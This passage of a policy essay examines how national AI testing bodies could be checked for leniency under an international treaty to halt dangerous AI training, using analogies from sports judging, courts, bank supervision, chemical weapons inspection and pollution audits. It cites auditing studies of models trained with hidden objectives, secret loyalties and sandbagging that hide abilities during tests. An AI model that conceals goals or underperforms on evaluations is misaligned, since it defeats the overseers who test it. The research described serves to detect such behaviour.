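Testers could also report a number, such as their estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous, instead of voting yes or no. Many sports that average judges' scores first drop the highest and lowest, a practice called trimming. In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) tested whether trimming changes how judges behave, using 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, where skiers perform tricks in a channel of snow. Until the 2018/19 season, organisers averaged the scores of five judges. From then on they mostly used six and dropped the two extremes.

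Before the change, judges scored compatriots 0.365 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the rest of the panel did for the same run. Afterwards the gap was 0.125 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The fall of about two-thirds was not statistically significant across the whole sample, but it was in the men's finals, where the gap dropped from 0.635 to 0.105. In the women's finals the gap hardly changed. Krumer and colleagues calculated that the extra judge could explain a fall of at most 20%, and attributed the rest mainly to trimming. A plausible reason is that judges want to avoid the embarrassment of having their scores crossed out on the results sheet.

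Trimming corrects for one biased tester but not for a bloc. If four honest bodies put the chance of danger at 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, and the home body puts it at 5%, the plain average is 43% and the trimmed average is 50%. If the bodies at 45% and 50% also switch to 5%, the plain average falls to 26% and the trimmed average to about 22%. Trimming makes the second result worse because it discards the highest honest estimate and keeps two of the three lenient ones.

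### National judges at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between states, has 15 judges of different nationalities and decides by majority. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them. Judges voted for their own country about 90% of the time when it was a party to the case. They also tended to side with countries about as rich as their own and, less clearly, with countries that had similar political systems. Posner and de Figueiredo found little or no evidence that military alliances influenced the votes.

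That last result is mildly encouraging for an AI pool, because in the worked example lenient allies did far more damage than a lenient home body. But the court's judges serve nine-year terms and their governments cannot dismiss them, whereas the director of a national testing institute may hold the post for only months. The judges also rule on legal arguments that both sides present in full, while testers must find their own evidence.

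The court lets judges hear cases about their own countries. If only one of the two parties has a judge of its nationality on the bench, the other may appoint one for that case. The two judges' loyalties then usually cancel out, and the remaining judges decide. The majority rule worked for the same reason in the example with a lenient home body and a hostile rival.

Outvoting a biased member does not make the losing side accept the result, however. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua, by 12 votes to 3 on the main points. The American judge's dissent did not change the outcome, but the US government rejected the judgment and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. A powerful enough government would also be hard to compel if it refused to halt its developers after a pooled finding.

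### European bank stress tests before and after central checking

Stress tests estimate whether banks would have enough capital to survive a bad recession. In 2010 a committee of European supervisors set a common scenario, and national supervisors did most of the testing of their own banks. Seven of the 91 banks failed the test, with a combined capital shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later losses in the Irish banking system forced the country to accept an international rescue.

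The European Central Bank (ECB) ran a more demanding exercise in 2014, just before it began supervising the euro area's largest banks. National supervisors still did much of the work, but the ECB set the method, reviewed the banks' loans in detail and had a central team challenge the national results. It found that 25 of 130 banks were short of capital, by €25 billion in total, and that the banks had overstated the value of their assets by €48 billion.

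The failure rate was therefore 19% in 2014, against 8% in 2010, but several things besides central checking had changed. The two exercises covered different banks and used different scenarios, pass marks and definitions of capital. Four more years of economic trouble had produced more bad loans. On the other hand, many banks had raised money before the 2014 test, and 12 of the 25 that fell short had filled the gap by the time the results came out. The ECB also had a reason to be strict, because it would later take the blame for any old problem it missed.

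The €48 billion correction is better evidence than the failure rate because it depends less on the hypothetical recession. Although these banks had published accounts and national supervisors had been watching them for years, a closer look at their loans still lowered the figures. Some of the correction came from applying one definition of a bad loan across all countries, so that part may reflect honest differences between national rules. For AI testing, the comparison suggests a common scenario is not enough if each home body applies it to its own developers. An outsider has to examine the underlying records, which for an AI model means the test transcripts as well as the scores.

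### Chemical samples sent to several laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) uses a form of independent testing. When its inspectors need a sample analysed away from the site, they must send it to at least two designated laboratories, which the OPCW has approved and regularly checks for skill. The OPCW's own laboratory divides and codes the samples. It also adds control samples whose contents it knows, so that a laboratory cannot be sure which samples came from the site.

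This procedure held up in a dispute in 2018. Britain accused Russia of poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a nerve agent in Salisbury, and asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently. The designated laboratories confirmed the British identification. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent, which suggested a different origin. The OPCW replied that the substance Lavrov meant came from a control sample it had prepared. Because the organisation had documented the contents of every sample, it could answer him within days. But the laboratories had identified only the chemical, not who used it, and Russia continued to deny responsibility.

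An AI pool could copy some of this by giving each testing body an identical copy of a model, or identical access to one, and recording exactly what each received. Hiding the model's origin would be harder, because testers can often recognise a well-known developer's model from the way it writes. Good testers can also disagree about whether an AI model meant to deceive anyone, whereas good laboratories should find the same chemical in the same sample.

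### A single international authority

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. MIRI is an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. The draft relies mainly on a fixed cap, which bans all training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a level that some well-known models had already passed. Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit based on what a model can do, but they point out that nobody can reliably predict this before training.

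The draft also contains a conditional halt for runs below the cap. Developers would have to report any run above 10²² operations, and an international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, could monitor it and demand copies of the partly trained model. If the monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body could pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it judged they could safely continue. It could therefore impose something close to either an own-firm or a collective halt. But the models it tested would be much smaller than today's frontier models, because the cap would already have stopped the largest runs.

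An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would oversee the Technical Body, and each member could veto the Body's decisions. The draft contains two opposite decision rules. A monitored run can start only if American and Chinese inspectors both approve it in writing, so either country can block it. If a run is ordered to pause, either country can veto the order, so the pause lasts only if both accept it. An American government that wanted to protect an American developer could let the international staff test as strictly as they chose and then overrule them.

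The other side would at least see such a veto, whereas a government that shields a developer through a weak test can deny it. China could respond by refusing to approve any further American runs. That threat might deter careless vetoes, but it could also stop all monitored training over one disagreement. Scher and colleagues gave the two countries this much power because they thought no agreement could work without both countries, and a superpower probably would not sign a treaty that let international officials shut down its AI industry over its objections.

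The Director-General, who heads the Technical Body, would also depend on both governments. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can renew the appointment once, with both decisions made by consensus. A Director-General who hoped for a second term would need to avoid angering either the US or Chinese government. A single longer term would weaken that incentive.

Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, another version of the treaty text, lets an agency called the ISIA pause training. A run may go ahead after 30 days if the agency has neither responded nor given notice that it needs longer. A government could exploit this rule by keeping the agency short of staff. The ISIA would keep the details of declared runs to itself unless it found a violation, while the Technical Body would share them with the United States and China so that each could make its own checks. Sharing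 increases the risk of leaks, but it also means a suspicious government doesn't have to rely on an international official's word.

### The existing network of testing bodies

The nearest thing to a pool today is the international network behind the guidance on shared methods. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but its current name refers to measurement instead of safety. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

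Without China, the network could not credibly judge a dispute between the two leading AI powers. Many of its members are American allies, and several depend on American developers for early access to models. If the network voted on an American model, Beijing would have reason to expect the American testing body's friends to be lenient too, as in one case of the worked example. A panel voting on a Chinese model would include China's main rival but no Chinese tester. Admitting China would help with both problems, but the other members would have to share testing methods that some of them now regard as sensitive.

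The members have some useful experience of working together, including joint tests of AI agents. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, written for independent evaluators. In a separate publication, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold details that would help attackers or let developers train for the test. A voting pool would need a rule like this so that its members could examine one another's evidence.

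The guidance covers only automated tests of what models can do, a small part of what a halt treaty would require. It leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break through a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave, which are the most relevant to loss of control. It also leaves out how to interpret results. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

The network's published role gives it no power to make findings about a model, and it has no voting rule for deciding whether a model is dangerous. Its members could start to fill this gap without a treaty. They could each test the same public model for signs of misalignment, using their own methods, and record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. After a few rounds, they would know how often they agree, how often they miss the same things, and whether any of them goes easier on models from its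 own country. The worked example had to use invented numbers for all three.

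## Reviewing the national testers and settling disputed results

Cross-national and pooled testing both require a government to let foreigners test its developers' models. It is less intrusive to leave the testing to the national tester and have outsiders check its work. The outsiders can review its rules and staff, send it models whose faults they already know, or repeat some of its tests. The members also need a way to settle disputes when one of them refuses to accept a clean result.

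### Peer review of national systems

In peer reviews run by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), experts from other countries examine a member's laws against money laundering and how well they work in practice, and the membership then adopts the report. In October 2025 it adopted the reports on Belgium and Malaysia, the first from a new round of reviews that gives more weight to results (FATF 2025). Reviewers of AI testing would also need to emphasize results, because a testing body can have an excellent manual and still never examine a domestic model closely.

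A country with serious weaknesses goes on a "grey list" and commits to fixing them by agreed deadlines. In June 2026 the task force added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq, and removed Algeria and Namibia after successful visits to both (FATF (2026)). The worst cases go on a second list, often called the blacklist. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported that in October the FATF was still asking governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to check dealings with Myanmar more closely.

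Some evidence suggests that listing changes behaviour. At three meetings between October 2025 and October 2026, the FATF took ten countries off the grey list, including Nigeria and South Africa, which had completed their plans. But some of these governments might have made the same reforms anyway, and listing does not always work quickly. Vietnam stayed on the list in October with a warning about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

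Politics can affect which countries the FATF lists, because its members decide by consensus. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine repeatedly asked it to blacklist Russia, but Russia was still not on the blacklist in October 2026. Russia's controls had done fairly well in an earlier evaluation, so politics may not be the only reason. Listing also puts the most pressure on countries that need foreign banks more than foreign banks need them. An AI blacklist would have much less effect on the United States or China, because other countries want to use their models.

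The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits the laws, staff, licensing and inspections of national aviation authorities, and publicly flags a country with a significant safety problem. After ICAO flagged Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand set up a new regulator and made its airlines qualify again for their licences, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. The threat to Thai airlines probably did more to bring about these changes than the warning did.

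Audits like these can expose a testing body that lacks money, staff or independence. An AI reviewer could ask who can dismiss the director, whether ministers see results before publication, and whether the body has extended tests more often after alarming results than after clean ones. But a sound institution can still make a lenient decision. For example, an audit of the FAA's procedures might not have predicted how long it would wait to ground the 737 MAX.

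### Trial models with a planted fault

A more direct check is to give each national body trial models in which the organisers have planted a dangerous tendency, and see whether the body finds it. Because the organisers know what they planted, they can measure the body's catch rate, the share of faulty models it detects. Trial models would also let an honest body show that it is reliable even if its country builds only safe models.

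Researchers have already run exercises like this. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, teams investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated auditor that found the objective in 13% of its attempts at the same task. The auditor tended to fixate on its first ideas, and its success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many copies and combined the copies' findings.

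Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a particular country, and had learned not to confess it. An automated auditor that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its runs, even though it could submit ten guesses. The best extra tool raised this to 58%. With that tool, the auditor succeeded in about 87% of runs on the easiest group of models, but the tool gave little or no advantage on the hardest. The auditor ran on a small model from 2025, so one running on a current model would probably do better.

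These results suggest that the organisers should compare testing bodies only with others that received the same trial models, since the catch rate depends heavily on how the faults were made. They should also plant several kinds of fault, because a tool that helps testers find one kind can make them worse at finding another. When the auditor in *AuditBench* could read records from a separate automated testing tool, it identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without the records. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60.

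Some of the models should be harmless, because a body that flagged every model would otherwise get a perfect score. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners included harmless models in an exercise on sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team spent 160 working hours on five models and judged only one correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models further, the team got two of the five right. One team and five models are too few to measure how good testers are generally, but the result shows that a competent and honest body could do badly. A low catch rate is therefore weak evidence that a body is shielding its country's developers, unless other bodies do much better on the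 same models.

#### Why the trial has to be blind

A testing body will try harder if it knows it is being tested. A high score then shows that its staff can find a danger, but not that they would use that skill on a domestic developer's real model. To test whether they would, the organisers would have to make them believe the trial model was a real one.

A trial should reassure a suspicious rival less if the testing body can recognise the trial models. In the earlier example, an honest body caught 80% of dangerous models and a lenient one caught 20%, and after five clean results the rival thought there was a 74% chance that the body was lenient. Suppose the body then catches four of five trial models. If it could not tell them from real ones, the rival's estimate should fall to about 4%. If a lenient body would recognise a trial half the time, the estimate should fall only to about 52%. If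 a lenient body knew about the trial, it would do as well as an honest one, so the estimate should stay at 74%.

Organisers could also run both announced and disguised trials and compare the results. If a body catches eight out of ten announced trial models but only four out of ten disguised ones, skill alone does not easily explain the gap. However, an honest body with a 60% chance of catching each model in either kind of trial would still show a gap at least that large about 5% of the time, so the gap would justify a closer review rather than a penalty.

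Disguised trials would also discourage shielding. Suppose that of every 100 models sent to a body, ten are trial models with planted faults, and 5% of the other 90, or about 4.5, are dangerous. A body that hides an alarming result would then have a 69% chance of hiding a planted fault, and the organisers would know. If 30% of the real models were dangerous, the chance would be only 27%. Disguised trials therefore deter shielding best when real dangers are rare, which is also when it is hardest to judge a body's honesty from its record of real findings.

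Keeping such trials secret would be difficult. The home body usually knows which models its country's developers are training, so a convincing trial model would have to be an altered copy of one of them. The developer would need to cooperate, and it could warn the body. International staff could instead alter randomly chosen copies on the developer's own machines without saying which. They would have to keep the faulty copies isolated and delete them afterwards. They would also need to deposit a sealed record before each trial, so that a finding against a trial model did not stop real training and a government could not dismiss a genuine finding as a trial.

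### Repeat checks in Gujarat

Another remedy is to change what testers gain from leniency. The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Auditors often charged less than the measurements would have cost, which suggested that some had not taken them.

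*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, on 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges that did not compete for the same work made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose figures came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

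Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory's emissions within the legal limit, often just below it. The reforms cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so lack of skill could not have been the main reason for their false reports. The factories also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

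Factories could replace these auditors with more lenient ones, and taking away that choice removed much of the auditors' reason to lie. An AI developer cannot choose its national testing body, but the government that owns the body may itself want a clean result. Paying the body from an international fund would protect its budget, but the government could still replace its director. A bonus for accuracy would also be tiny compared with what a country stands to lose from a halt. Random assignment would help only if it sent models to other countries' testers, and then the country would no longer be testing its own developers.

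Repeat checks are the easiest of the reforms to copy, but Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not measure the effect of the checks alone. They argue that unless auditors were randomly assigned to firms, checks would give them only a weak incentive to report accurately, because a reputation for leniency would still win them business. Likewise, repeat checks on a national AI testing body would do little if its government valued leniency and faced no consequences when the checks exposed it.

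Because there are few frontier models, rechecking only a sample of them could easily miss one that a testing body has shielded. If the body tests ten models a year and shields one, rechecking two at random would catch the shielded one only 20% of the time. Rechecking part of every test would work better. If the body has kept 200 records from testing one model and graded 20 of them too generously, a random sample of 40 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of those 20. The checkers would also have to run some tests of their own on the same copy of the model to find tests that the body avoided or ran with little effort.

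### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

Routine checks will not settle every dispute, so a halt treaty would probably also let members demand a retest. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can similarly demand a challenge inspection at short notice, anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters vote.

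The OPCW, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, said in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no country had ever requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect. None appears to have done so since. Countries have instead asked the OPCW for other kinds of missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain.

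A dispute over Sudan has also stayed below that level so far. The *Washington Post* had reported evidence that the Sudanese authorities had secretly stockpiled chlorine for weapons and tested chlorine bombs. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), the OPCW's director-general said in November 2026 that some members had asked for clarification under the article of the convention that also provides for challenge inspections, and that the organisation had offered Sudan technical help.

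Countries probably avoid challenge inspections mainly because requesting one is a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused country can say it has been cleared, and it may demand an inspection in return. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the suspected violation. In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection. A first request is harder still because there is no precedent. Greengarden (2020) called the idea "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

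The threat of an inspection might still have deterred some violations, but an AI treaty should not rely on a right that governments are so reluctant to use. The OPCW's permanent staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as its director-general reminded members in October 2025 (OPCW 2025). A halt treaty could give its review staff that power, much as the European Commission can test cars without waiting for a complaint. If the staff also did retests at random, being retested would seem less like an accusation.

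### A procedure for a disputed clean result

Any member, or the review staff, should be able to ask for a retest. A member could first ask questions in confidence and ask for a retest only if the answers were poor. Staff at a developer or testing body would need a safe way to report a suppressed result. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests regular in-person interviews, because a government or company could otherwise stop its employees from contacting inspectors.

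#### Records

A retest is of little use if the model has changed since the original test, so the developer should keep the exact copy that the national testing body tested. The testing body should keep its test plan, every prompt and setting, the number of attempts, the complete transcripts and its reasons for dismissing any alarms. Wasil and colleagues list interviews, audits of documents and training records, and code reviews among the ways to inspect a developer, and reviewers could examine a testing body in much the same way.

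All of these files could stay in the home country. When the home body announced its result, it would give the reviewers only a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it lets reviewers check later that they have received the originals. The treaty should count missing records against the home body, or a government could defeat any review by keeping none. Poor records at WADA made the review of the Chinese swimmers' case harder.

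#### Whether training pauses during the retest

Unless a developer has to pause during a retest, it could finish training the disputed model, or start using it widely in its own work, before the retest is complete. But if the pause were automatic, a rival could hold up a developer merely by making a complaint. If nine other members could each demand one two-week pause a year, together they could stop a developer's training for 18 weeks of the year.

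Whether to pause depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous and how likely a dangerous model is to do serious harm before the retest ends. In the arbitrary units used earlier, the country loses 1000 if a dangerous model does such harm. Suppose it loses 1 from a two-week pause, which would prevent any harm during those weeks. The pause is worthwhile if the product of the two probabilities exceeds 0.1%. If a suspicious government puts the chance of danger at 22%, as in the earlier example after a run of clean results, the chance of harm within the two weeks needs to be only about 0.5%. If the chance of danger is 2%, the chance of harm needs to be 5%.

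A short automatic pause therefore seems reasonable for a well-founded complaint, but the treaty would have to limit it. It could allow one per training run, no matter who complains, and require a neutral panel to approve any more. The pause would cover only the disputed model, even under a collective trigger, so a complaint could not stop training worldwide. A rival could still time its complaint to do the most damage, and an ally of the home country could use up the automatic pause early with a weak complaint. A quick check by the panel before any pause began would limit both abuses, but it would delay the pause by a day or two.

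Another safeguard would be to make the complaining country pause a comparable training run of its own. This would deter baseless complaints from a country with leading developers. It would be less of a deterrent to a country that was behind, which might lose less from the pause than its rival, and a country with no frontier developers would have nothing to pause. The treaty could instead make a country that repeatedly brought baseless complaints pay for the delays and lose its right to trigger an automatic pause.

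One compromise is to let training continue but ban any use of the model outside the tests. This would cost the developer less and discourage tactical complaints. It would be unsafe for a model that could do harm during training, such as one that learns by working with real software on an insecure network.

#### Who decides

The home country and the country that complained should not vote on a disputed result. Letting them vote can look awkward. Sudan, for example, won a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2024, and the council is now examining the allegations against Sudan's army. On 24 November 2026 members approved a new list of African countries without Sudan, but the new term does not begin until May 2027, according to Matiashe (2026), in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*. An AI treaty could instead give the decision to a small panel drawn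 from countries that neither side had rejected in advance, using one of the voting rules for pooled testing. The United States and China might refuse to join without a veto, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues assumed. In that case, the treaty could at least require them to explain any veto publicly.

The panel should first decide only whether the model meets the halt condition. Deciding whether the home body was lenient may take months, and training should not continue in the meantime if the model is dangerous. The panel would still have to answer both questions, or the dispute could continue for a long time, as it did after the swimmers' case.

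The treaty needs a rule for whether training may resume after an inconclusive retest. A sensible rule would let it resume, with further tests at set intervals, if the home body had kept full records and tested thoroughly. Otherwise, the pause would continue until someone tested the model properly.

### The cost of a proven case of shielding

A missed danger should not by itself lead to a penalty. Misalignment is hard enough to test for that honest testers will sometimes miss it, and punishing every miss would teach governments to hide them. Reviewers would need evidence that the leniency was deliberate, such as a suppressed result or much weaker testing of domestic models than of foreign ones.

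The most natural penalty is for other members to stop accepting the body's clean results. Until the body completed reforms like those the FATF demands of a grey-listed country, its country's developers would need clearance from foreign testers to continue training above the threshold. This would hurt the government that had shielded its developers and protect other members from further misses. For repeated cases, members could restrict sales of that country's models or sales of chips to its developers.

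The penalty has to be large if exposure is unlikely. In the earlier model, suppose a leading state under an own-firm trigger thinks there is a 20% chance that its AI model is dangerous. Reporting the danger would avoid an expected 80 units of harm, but the state would lose 120 units from the halt, so it gains 40 by staying silent. If the chance of being caught is 25%, the penalty must be above 160 to deter silence, which is more than the state would lose from the halt itself. If the chance is 70%, a penalty of about 57 is enough. Repeat checks and disguised trials make exposure more likely, so they can deter silence better than harsher penalties, especially from a superpower that other members would be afraid to punish.
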